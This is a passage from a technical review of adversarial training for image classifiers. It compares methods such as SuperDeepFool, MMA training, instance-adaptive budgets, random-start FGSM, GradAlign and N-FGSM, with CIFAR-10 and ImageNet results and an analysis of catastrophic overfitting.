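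FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the network's outputs by a constant does not change its result. These properties are useful in testing, but FAB requires a lot of computation for training. In a comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues on an ordinary ImageNet network, FAB used 900 gradient computations per image and found perturbations with a median Euclidean length of 0.10. SuperDeepFool reached 0.09 with 37 gradient computations, while DeepFool reached 0.31 with 23.

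SuperDeepFool instead uses the projection described earlier, which has the formula

x ← x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

Here x₀ is the original image, x̃ is the point that DeepFool found, and w is the gradient at x̃ of the difference between the new class's score and the original class's score. The projection leaves the perturbation unchanged if it is parallel to w, and otherwise turns and shortens it.

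The timing of the correction affects the size of the perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone found perturbations with a median length of 0.15, using 14 gradient computations. Projecting after every DeepFool step reduced the median to 0.13 with 22 computations, and running DeepFool to the boundary before each projection reduced it to 0.10 with 32. The researchers speculate that frequent projections undo some of DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

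They then repeated the DDN training experiment with SuperDeepFool and compared the result with the network from Rony's group, using AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Norm and test budget | DDN training | SuperDeepFool training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| Euclidean, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| Euclidean, 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| Euclidean, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
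| Maximum, 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Maximum, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| Maximum, 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% |

The 67.5% accuracy measured with AutoAttack is almost exactly what Rony's group reported, which confirms that DDN training produced real Euclidean robustness. The advantage of SuperDeepFool is less certain. The median perturbation needed to fool the network rose by 38%, from 0.73 to 1.01, but robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 rose by only 0.6 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. The SuperDeepFool network's accuracy also falls at an oddly uneven rate, by 3.4, 11.6 and 4.2 points over successive increases of 0.1 in the Euclidean budget, while the DDN network's accuracy falls by between 5 and 6 points each time.

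Even if the gain is real, a better direction may not have caused it. The SuperDeepFool network trained on perturbed images for 60 epochs instead of 30, with a cap of 2.6 instead of 1, and either change could have improved its robustness. Separating the effect of direction from these changes would require training with both attacks under the same cap and schedule.

### Why training at the boundary widens the margin

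Rony's group justified its training by the intuition that each update pushes the boundary away from the image, and conceded that the method lacked the theoretical guarantees of Mądry's. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, provided a theoretical argument. MMA stands for max-margin adversarial, and the method minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ L(x)

The first sum is over correctly classified images, where d(x) is the margin and d_max is the limit beyond which a larger margin no longer improves the objective. The second sum is an ordinary classification loss on the misclassified images, weighted by β.

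The difficulty is that d(x) is the solution of a minimisation problem that depends on the network's weights. Let M(δ) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class under the perturbation δ. M is negative when the prediction is correct and zero on the boundary, so M = 0 at the minimal perturbation δ* and M < 0 at every shorter one. If a small weight update lowers M at δ*, the network classifies that point correctly and the boundary moves outwards. For a smooth M and the Euclidean norm, lowering M by a small amount h adds about h / ‖∇M‖₂ to the margin, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image.

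So ordinary gradient descent on the loss at δ* can increase the margin. Ding and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, assuming the nearest boundary point is unique. The update must also be small, because a large one could bring another part of the boundary closer.

Training at a fixed budget can reduce the margin when the budget exceeds it. Suppose that M = t − 2 along the attack direction, where t is the size of the perturbation in units of 1/255. The margin is 2, the value of t at which M is zero, and M is 6 at a budget of 8. An update might change the function to M = 0.7·(t − 1). This meets the training objective by lowering M at the full budget from 6 to 4.9, but it also reduces the margin from 2 to 1.

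Ding's group states that, in general, a successful update raises a lower bound on the margin when the budget is below the margin, but only an upper bound when the budget is above it. In the example, this upper bound is the distance at which M reaches its old value of 6, and it rises from 8 to about 9.6 while the margin shrinks.

Fixed-budget training often works anyway, as the network from Mądry's group shows, but the theory suggests that it should have trouble with large budgets. In maximum-norm experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD training with a fixed budget of 24/255 failed: clean accuracy was 10.9%, about chance for ten classes. Raising the budget gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs gave a clean accuracy of 58.4%.

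Ding and colleagues also tracked the Euclidean margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After PGD training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3. They conclude that PGD training enlarges the margins of easy images but not those of difficult ones.

### Finding a budget for each image

MMA training estimates δ* with an adapted form of PGD. It attacks each image with a budget equal to the margin estimated in the previous epoch, then searches along the resulting direction for the decision boundary and takes the distance to it as the new estimate. This search corrects the perturbation's length but not its direction, so the true margin may be smaller than the estimate. Images with margins above d_max do not contribute to the adversarial part of the loss.

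The instance-adaptive method of Balaji and colleagues is simpler. It stores a maximum-norm budget for each image and adjusts it once per epoch, without searching for the boundary itself. If the network withstands PGD at a budget 1.9/255 larger than the stored one, the larger budget becomes the target. If it withstands PGD only at the stored budget, the budget stays the same. If both attacks succeed, the target is 1.9/255 smaller than the stored budget. The method then moves the stored budget a tenth of the way to the target, so a CIFAR-10 budget changes by at most 0.19/255 per epoch.

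An untrained network misclassifies most images, which would quickly shrink all the budgets. Balaji's group therefore began with 5 or 10 epochs at a fixed budget of 8/255. The average budget later settled at around 11/255, and the images with the smallest budgets often looked ambiguous to people. The method needs one or two PGD runs to choose the budget and another to create the training image, so it uses two to three times as many attack steps as fixed-budget training.

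Both methods use the current network to measure an image's difficulty, so they cannot distinguish an image that really is close to another class from one that has a small margin because the network has learned it badly. A low budget is appropriate in the first case, but in the second the network may need more adversarial training. However, both methods let the budget grow again if training moves the boundary away from the image.

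Attack quality still matters, because a failed attack can make an image's margin look large. When an attack fails, instance-adaptive training raises the budget. MMA training treats the margin as very large and removes the image from the adversarial loss, while DDN training, according to Ding's group, uses the clean image. If the attack missed a nearby adversarial example, MMA and DDN therefore train less against the weakness they should correct.

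Ding and colleagues ran into this problem with an early version of MMA that, for correctly classified images, trained only on examples at the boundary. The loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding δ*. With perturbations limited to 8/255 in the maximum norm, the network's robust accuracy was 53.7% under PGD attacks computed on that network, but 46.3% when they added attacks computed on other networks. To make the loss steeper, they gave the clean images a third of the weight in training, and the gap between the two measurements fell from 7.4 points to 3.0.

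### Results across budgets

Ding's group compared the final version of MMA with fixed-budget training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured in the maximum norm. They counted an image as robust only if it withstood all 320 attacks, which included repeated 100-step PGD attacks on the network itself and PGD attacks computed on all the other networks in the study.

| Training method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
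|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD, budget 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| MMA, d_max 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, d_max 20/255 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 29.8% | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| MMA, d_max 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

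MMA is much less sensitive to its main setting, d_max, than PGD training is to its perturbation budget. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points, whereas doubling PGD's budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16.3. With d_max at 32/255, MMA has 0.8 points lower clean accuracy than PGD at 8/255, but 6.6 points higher robust accuracy at 16/255. This makes MMA useful if the attacker's budget is unknown.

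At 8/255, however, individual budgets make little difference. The best MMA network beats PGD training by 0.7 points, a gap small enough to be chance. TRADES beats PGD by 6.4 points with nearly the same clean accuracy. TRADES also uses a fixed budget, but its training loss combines a term for accuracy with a separate term for robustness. Ding's group downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it under the same conditions, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Still, the result gives no reason to think that the fixed budget was PGD training's main limitation at 8/255. The group suggests that MMA and TRADES could be combined.

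### The price at the nominal budget

A common objection is that individual budgets raise clean accuracy simply by demanding less robustness from difficult images. If so, robust accuracy should fall at the nominal budget, the one used to train the fixed-budget network. Balaji's experiments test this in the maximum norm, using PGD with 1,000 steps. Each cell gives the instance-adaptive result first and the fixed-budget result second:

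| Dataset and network | Nominal budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 87.3% / 83.2% | 41.2% / 42.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 8/255 | 91.3% / 86.9% | 46.5% / 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 63.9% / 55.1% | 17.1% / 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 8/255 | 68.8% / 59.6% | 24.4% / 25.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 62.7% / 51.0% | 22.7% / 35.8% |

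The objection holds in four of the five cases, with losses ranging from about one point to 13. Only the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 gains on both measures. Its clean accuracy is 91.3% in the paper's main results but 90.7% in two other tables, both well above the baseline. But its robust accuracy falls from 62.8% to 58.2% under attacks computed on a separately trained copy.

On CIFAR-10, MMA's trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on d_max. With d_max at 12/255, clean accuracy is 3.4 points higher than with PGD at 8/255, but robust accuracy at 8/255 is 3.1 points lower. With d_max at 20/255, both accuracies are slightly higher than with PGD.

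Individual budgets can still be useful despite losing robustness at the nominal budget, because a smaller fixed budget also trades robustness for clean accuracy. The better comparison is how much robustness each method gives at the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Balaji and colleagues trained comparison networks at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and the instance-adaptive networks achieved better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than any of them.

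Their ImageNet experiment lacks this control, because its only baseline was trained at 16/255. The attacker had to make the network choose a randomly selected wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. The instance-adaptive ResNet-50 was more robust than the baseline at 4/255 (61.5% against 50.9%) and 8/255 (54.6% against 49.1%), but less robust at 12/255 (39.9% against 44.7%) and 16/255. A network trained at a fixed 8/255 might have shown much the same pattern.

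Most of these comparisons rely on PGD, which can overestimate robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report AutoAttack results for an MMA network trained in the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 88.0% on clean images and 67.6% under attack at a budget of 0.5. A network that Rice, Wong and Kolter trained with early-stopped PGD at a fixed budget scored 88.6% on clean images and the same 67.6% under attack. The networks may differ in size and training schedule, but these results suggest that individual budgets gave MMA no clear advantage in this setting.

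When the researchers replaced one of AutoAttack's components with SuperDeepFool, the MMA network's robust accuracy fell 4.2 points to 63.4%, while the early-stopped PGD network scored 68.4%. The researchers also report that SuperDeepFool and the attack it replaced fool nearly the same images, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of that size. The lower figure therefore needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, AutoAttack had overestimated the MMA network's robustness, and fixed-budget training with early stopping was the better method at this budget.

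## The collapse of single-step training and the effect of a smaller step

The methods in the previous section compute several gradients per training image to find the decision boundary. FGSM computes only one, so training with it takes the least computation of any gradient attack. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, FGSM training tends to end in catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays robust to FGSM but loses all its robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues, who named the failure, found that starting FGSM from a random point could prevent it. Later researchers asked whether the random start worked only because it shortened the attack's perturbations.

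### How a collapse unfolds

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a collapse while training a ResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average PGD loss on test images was at most 1.05 times the FGSM loss, so the single step solved the inner maximisation almost as well as PGD did. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about as high as such networks score on clean images.

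This can happen because FGSM training lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM reaches. A network can achieve that by lowering the loss throughout the perturbation budget, which makes it robust, or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image no longer leads to a harmful perturbation. In the second case, FGSM produces easy training examples, so the training loss falls even though PGD would still find harmful perturbations.

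A collapsed network has no robustness to PGD even on its training images, where an ordinarily overfitted network would do well, so the collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack dropped suddenly. For plain FGSM, this early stopping kept robust accuracy at 38.9%, but clean accuracy was 71.1%, against 85.2% after the full training run. Most robust accuracies in this section were measured using PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

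### Starting from a random point

Wong and colleagues first change every pixel value by a random amount η between −ε and ε, and compute the gradient at the resulting point:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇L(x + η)), −ε, ε)

They recommend a step size α of 1.25 times the budget, or 10/255 for a budget of 8/255. Their CIFAR-10 results show how much depends on the starting point and the step size:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
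|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| From the previous batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| From a random point, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| From a random point, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| From a random point, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Training took 12 minutes on one graphics card with the recommended step and 69 minutes with PGD-7. On MNIST, Wong's group also used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact robustness of small networks without relying on any attack. At a budget of 0.1, this method certified 96.8% of test images after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness was real in that case. The group concluded that a rough solution of the inner maximisation is enough for training, although PGD-7 was still 4.6 points better on CIFAR-10.

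They attributed the benefit to the variety of the perturbations. FGSM from the original image changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, up or down, and they suggested that the network becomes robust only to changes of that size. PGD attacks on collapsed networks did tend to find perturbations with smaller changes. The collapse with a step of 16/255 also fits this explanation, because such a step pushes every pixel value to the edge of the budget from any starting point.

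Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by pushing every pixel value of the PGD-10 perturbations to the edge of the budget before training on them. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD-10, so a network can become robust without training on any perturbation from the interior of the budget. The perturbations only have to raise the loss enough, and FGSM's no longer did after the collapse.

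### A shorter perturbation

Their own explanation starts with the clipping. Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step is 10/255 and the gradient is positive for some pixel value. If the random start has raised that value by 6/255, the step brings the total change to 16/255 and clipping reduces it to 8/255. If the random start has lowered it by 6/255, the total change after the step is only 4/255. Many pixel values therefore change by less than the budget allows, and the whole perturbation has a smaller Euclidean length than FGSM's.

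Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculated the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, FGSM with a random start produces perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 7.1/255 per coordinate, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. With a step of 16/255 the size is exactly 8/255, so the random start no longer makes the perturbation smaller. Wong's group found that training collapsed with steps above 11/255, and a step of 11/255 gives a size of about 7.4/255.

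A shorter perturbation helps because the leading error in FGSM's linear approximation comes from the loss's curvature and grows with the square of the perturbation's length. If the loss curves equally in all directions, shortening the perturbation from 8/255 to 7.1/255 per pixel value reduces this error by about a fifth.

If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as the random start. Trained at a budget of 8/255, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that reducing the step size is the more direct remedy and that randomness is not important in itself. But all three networks were trained with early stopping. The comparison therefore shows that the smaller step and the random start reached similar robustness before any collapse, but it doesn't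 show whether a step of 7/255 prevents collapse.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, give reason to doubt that it does. They trained for 200 epochs instead of 30, at the same budget and without early stopping. With plain FGSM, a step of 5/255 gave a final robust accuracy of 36.4%, but 6/255 gave 0.1% and 7/255 gave 0.03%. Using the safe step of 5/255 amounts to training against a smaller budget than the one used in the test, which limits the robustness it can give.

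Training with a random start and a step of 8/255 did not collapse in their set-up, and its best robust accuracy was 43.6%. By the formula, this attack has a root-mean-square change of 6.5/255, so its perturbations were longer than those of the 6/255 steps that led to collapse. At least in long training, then, shorter perturbations alone do not explain how the random start prevents collapse.

Neither remedy works at large budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, plain FGSM worked up to a budget of 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found that the random start already failed at 8/255, so the limit varies between experiments. The perturbations grow with the budget, and so does the error of the linear approximation. A step short enough to avoid collapse leaves much of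 a large budget unused. At 16/255, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that random-start training collapsed with any step longer than half the budget.

### Gradients that stop agreeing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also traced the collapse to a change in the gradient's direction. They measured this change with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A value of 1 means the gradient has the same direction everywhere within the budget, as FGSM assumes, and a value near 0 means gradients at nearby points are almost at right angles.

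In the earlier example with the loss change d₁ + 0.2·d₂ − 1.5·d₁², the gradient at the start is (1, 0.2). At (0.1, 0) it is (0.7, 0.2), and its cosine with the starting gradient is above 0.99. At (0.5, 0) it is (−0.5, 0.2) and the cosine is −0.84, so the starting gradient is accurate only for short steps.

During the collapse at epoch 23, gradient alignment on the test images fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell with it, so FGSM was moving images in a direction almost unrelated to PGD's. Changing the length of the FGSM step could not have corrected its direction.

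The same failure occurred in a network with a single layer of four convolutional filters, trained at 10/255, where the cause is easier to see. One filter had become a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. A ReLU network's gradient depends on which units are active, and a little noise in the image now activated many of this filter's units. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. They could not identify any such filters in deep networks.

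Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(x + δ) + λ · [1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))]

Here δ is the ordinary full-length FGSM perturbation, η is a random point within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. GradAlign leaves the attack as it is and trains the network to keep a loss surface on which a single step remains accurate. The results on CIFAR-10, without early stopping, are averages over five runs:

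| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD-2 | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| PGD-10 | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign makes the biggest difference at a budget of 16/255, where both FGSM variants without it collapse. PGD-2 is also unreliable there, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, so a second attack step does not rule out a collapse. FGSM with GradAlign does not collapse even at 32/255, although its clean accuracy is only 23%.

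GradAlign is harder to justify at 8/255. Its penalty contains gradients with respect to the image, which must be differentiated again to update the weights, so training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. PGD-2 needs three gradient computations where FGSM needs two, so it should take about 1.5 times as long, and it reaches slightly higher robust accuracy than GradAlign. The gap at 8/255 is larger on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with 42.1% for GradAlign, 47.3% for PGD-2 and 52.1% for PGD-10.

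GradAlign was also robust to AutoAttack, so its robustness was not just an artefact of PGD. Its robust accuracy was lower than under PGD, however, at 44.5% for 8/255 (compared with 42.8% for the random start) and 20.6% for 16/255 (more than eight points below the PGD figure). Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose λ using the test sets, which may have inflated the results slightly. But the results were not very sensitive to λ, since values from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% under PGD at 16/255.

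Results with other gradient penalties support the diagnosis. CURE penalises differences in size and direction between the gradients at the original image and at the FGSM point. Combined with FGSM training, it prevented the collapse at both budgets and reached 47.3% and 25.4%. A penalty on the size of the gradient alone worked at 8/255 but was unstable at 16/255, averaging 13.6% with a standard deviation of 11 points.

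The ImageNet results fit this pattern less well. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign made almost no difference to robustness. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after about three epochs, even though its perturbations are shorter than those of plain FGSM. Its final robust accuracy was 0.1%, against 20.6% for plain FGSM. The experiment took too much compute to repeat with different random seeds, so this may have been an unlucky run.

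### Attack steps that lower the loss

Gradient alignment requires an additional gradient at a second point. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, used a simpler warning sign, the number of abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss falls during the attack step:

L(x + η) > L(x + η + δ)

where η is the random start and δ is the attack step.

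In random-start training at 16/255, a few abnormal examples appeared well before the collapse, and the loss surface was more curved around them than around other images. The number of abnormal examples rose 19-fold at the collapse in epoch 9, and one epoch later it was about 66 times the earlier level. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly 0% in 18 weight updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

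Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the network and the distorted network produces more of them. The timing alone cannot establish that training on these examples contributes to the distortion, because a distorted loss surface would produce them even if training on them were harmless. Leaving them out of training, which is a better test, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so the examples seem to speed up the distortion without being its only cause.

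Their remedy is a penalty on the abnormal examples in each batch:

λ₁ · (n/m) · [λ₂ · (average fall in loss) + λ₃ · max(0, D_abnormal − D_normal)]

Here n of the m images are abnormal, and D is the average squared change that the attack step causes in the network's outputs. The penalty discourages both falls in the loss and output changes larger than those of normal examples. The fraction n/m makes the penalty stronger as abnormal examples become more common. These quantities come from outputs that training can reuse, so the method needs no extra attack steps. Lin and colleagues report that the method prevented the collapse across several datasets, networks and budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) still closely links abnormal examples to the onset of the collapse, and also gives a newer explanation based on shortcuts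 in the network's weights.

A fall in the loss is not enough to tell whether the step was too long or went in the wrong direction. To investigate this, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saved a network just before it collapsed under plain FGSM at 8/255, then resumed training and tested it batch by batch. For the first 140 batches, longer FGSM perturbations fooled the network more often than shorter ones, as they should.

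Over about the next 250 batches, accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Accuracy under FGSM rose to almost the same level at every step size tested, from a fifth of the full step upwards. The FGSM direction had stopped working, so a different step size would not have made the attack effective at this stage.

Short steps became the most effective only afterwards, when a new decision boundary formed along the FGSM direction. Accuracy was then lowest at about a fifth of the full step length and rose again with longer steps. The network at this later stage resembles the one in which Teymourian's group found that a step of 2/255 did more damage than one of 6/255. Methods that choose a step size for each image can exploit this pattern, but in this run it appeared after the network had already lost its robustness.

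### Collapse with steps that are too short

DeepFool can also be used to test whether overlong steps cause the collapse, because each of its steps is meant to end just past the estimated boundary. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on perturbations from a single maximum-norm DeepFool step, which takes far less computation than running DeepFool to the end.

At a budget of 8/255, this training also collapsed. Robustness to PGD began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The decline took about 30 epochs, compared with one or two for FGSM.

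During the collapse, the DeepFool steps shrank until they no longer fooled the network. No new boundary formed along the attack direction, and longer perturbations remained more effective than shorter ones. DeepFool takes a shorter step when the network is steeper at the original image. Consistent with this, the researchers measured a sudden rise in the size of the loss gradient after the collapse. They also found that the true margins had shrunk, making the network more vulnerable than before, but DeepFool underestimated the distance to the boundary and stopped short of it.

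A shorter step would remedy FGSM's late failure, but the collapse of one-step DeepFool training would need a longer one. Training can make the gradient misleading, and an automatic step size computed from that gradient can then be wrong. One-step DeepFool training did not collapse at a budget of 6/255. With a random start, it did not collapse even at 16/255, though it was less robust at that budget than other methods.

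### Longer perturbations without a collapse

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also separated the effect of a perturbation's length from that of its direction. They computed random-start perturbations with various step sizes and stretched each one to the Euclidean length of the plain FGSM perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, training with steps of up to three quarters of the budget did not collapse and reached a final robust accuracy of between 34% and 36%, which suggests that length alone does not cause the collapse.

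With a small step, most of the perturbation comes from the random start, so the perturbation's direction is closer to noise than to the sign of the gradient. This made training less likely to collapse, but it also weakened the attack. At its best epoch, the network trained with steps of a quarter of the budget had 34.1% robust accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the one trained with steps of three quarters, although all the perturbations had the same length.

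In these perturbations, more noise left less room for the gradient step. Clipping has a similar effect in the ordinary random-start method. In the earlier example, a pixel value that began at 6/255 moved only 2/255 of the intended 10/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli therefore removed the clipping. At a budget of 8/255, with a step of the same size, the best robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.7%. The robust accuracy was close to the 46.6% they measured for GradAlign. Without clipping, training worked up to a budget of 11/255 instead of 8/255.

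De Jorge and colleagues went further with N-FGSM, which also enlarges the noise:

δ = η + ε · sign(∇L(x + η)), with each entry of η between −2ε and 2ε

They treat the noise as data augmentation, a random variation of the training image that is separate from the attack. The attack starts from the noisy image and takes a full FGSM step, without clipping the result to the budget around the original image. A pixel value can therefore change by up to three times the budget, or 24/255 for a budget of 8/255.

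These perturbations are much longer than FGSM's. If the noise and the sign of the gradient are independent, the mean squared change per pixel value is (2ε)²/3 + ε². This gives a root-mean-square change of about 1.53ε, or 12.2/255, compared with 7.1/255 for the random-start method and 8/255 for plain FGSM. The length explanation also fails if the perturbation is measured from the noisy image, where the attack computes its gradient, because the step from there is exactly as long as a plain FGSM step.

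Even so, N-FGSM did not collapse at the large budgets where the ordinary random start failed. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, de Jorge and colleagues report robust accuracy equal to or better than GradAlign's, in a third of the training time. Clipping around the original image lowered robustness, especially as the noise grew. Without clipping, preventing a collapse in all settings required noise larger than the budget.

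Step length alone therefore does not explain catastrophic overfitting, although shortening the step can delay or prevent it in some set-ups. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image, as GradAlign's penalty does, and so keeps the single step accurate. Their plots of the loss surface at the end of training support this. FGSM and the random start left a distorted surface, while the surfaces for N-FGSM and GradAlign looked similar and undistorted.

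## Choosing a step size for each image

A network that has collapsed under FGSM training may withstand a full attack step but fail against a shorter one. Using the same step size for every image then produces weak training examples, so several methods choose a size for each image. The three methods below keep FGSM's direction, the sign of the gradient, and change only how far the image moves along it. They can therefore correct the length of the single attack step but not its direction.

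### Short steps that do more damage

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, studied random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They plotted the loss around a training image during catastrophic overfitting. At first, the network classified the image correctly after the FGSM step. After training on the resulting example, it was still correct at the full step but misclassified the image over a range of smaller steps in the same direction. This range grew as training continued. They call this decision boundary distortion.

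The earlier two-pixel example follows the same pattern. When both pixel values change by t, the loss changes by 1.2t − 1.5t². If the classifier errs whenever the loss has risen by at least 0.2, it errs for every t between 0.24 and 0.56 but is correct at the full step, t = 1.

Kim and colleagues measure distortion on the images that the network classifies correctly both before the attack and after a full FGSM step. Distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassifies at some shorter step in the same direction. They test 100 step lengths for each image.

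In a run of 200 epochs, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy on the training images under PGD-7 dropped. The distortion disappeared at epoch 45 and robustness returned, but around epoch 72 the network collapsed again and did not recover. Networks trained with PGD-2 or TRADES showed no distortion.

Kim and colleagues conclude that single-step training fails because the perturbation has a fixed size, not because of its direction. The timing shows that distortion and collapse occur together, but not which comes first. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch test, short steps became the most effective only after the network had lost its robustness to PGD, which suggests that the collapse comes first.

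### Searching along the attack direction

The proposed remedy is to test several points on the way to the full perturbation. Let δ be the random-start FGSM perturbation, which includes both the noise and the attack step. The method looks for the smallest fraction of δ that fools the network f:

k* = min{k between 0 and 1 : f(x + kδ) ≠ y}

The method cannot test every fraction k of the perturbation δ, so it divides δ into equal parts and classifies the image at the end of each part. With three of these checkpoints, k is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Training uses the image at the first checkpoint that the network misclassifies, or the fully perturbed image if the network classifies all of them correctly. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, training uses the clean image.

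In the two-pixel example, the network misclassifies the image at the first of three checkpoints. The loss there is 0.233 higher than at the start, close to the largest possible increase along this direction, 0.24. But a search with few checkpoints can miss a narrow range of misclassified points. If the network misclassified the image only where the loss had risen by at least 0.235, that range would run from t = 0.34 to t = 0.46, and a search with two, three or four checkpoints would miss it.

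The search also changes the training examples for images without any distortion. Suppose the loss rises steadily along δ and the image crosses the decision boundary a quarter of the way along. The full step is then the strongest attack in this direction, but the search stops at a third of it. Kim and colleagues first say they aim to find the k with the highest loss, but they then use the smallest k that changes the label. Their method is therefore close to training at the decision boundary, which tends to favour clean accuracy over robustness at the full budget.

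Each checkpoint needs one forward pass, which computes the network's output but no gradient. FGSM training needs four passes per image, PGD-2 needs six, and the search needs four plus one for each checkpoint. If forward and backward passes took equally long, the search with two checkpoints would take as long as PGD-2. In practice, the search was slightly faster than PGD-2 even with four checkpoints. Passes without gradients need less memory, so a graphics card can process more images at once.

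These are the CIFAR-10 results after 200 epochs, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| Search, 2 checkpoints | 86.8% | 32.5% | 30.9% | 3.5 |
| Search, 3 checkpoints | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Search, 4 checkpoints | 87.8% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 4.4 |
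| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The search prevented the collapse and took far less time than GradAlign. With three checkpoints, it scored 1.4 points higher than GradAlign under AutoAttack, which is within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.2 points). PGD-2 took about half an hour longer than the search and was 2.5 points more robust, so the search has little advantage over adding a second attack step. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy under PGD-50 was 7.8% for the search and 10.3% for PGD-2.

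All these robust accuracies are low for a budget of 8/255, mainly because training for 200 epochs allowed ordinary overfitting. The network trained with the search withstood PGD-7 on nearly all its training images, but it withstood PGD-50 on only about a third of the test images.

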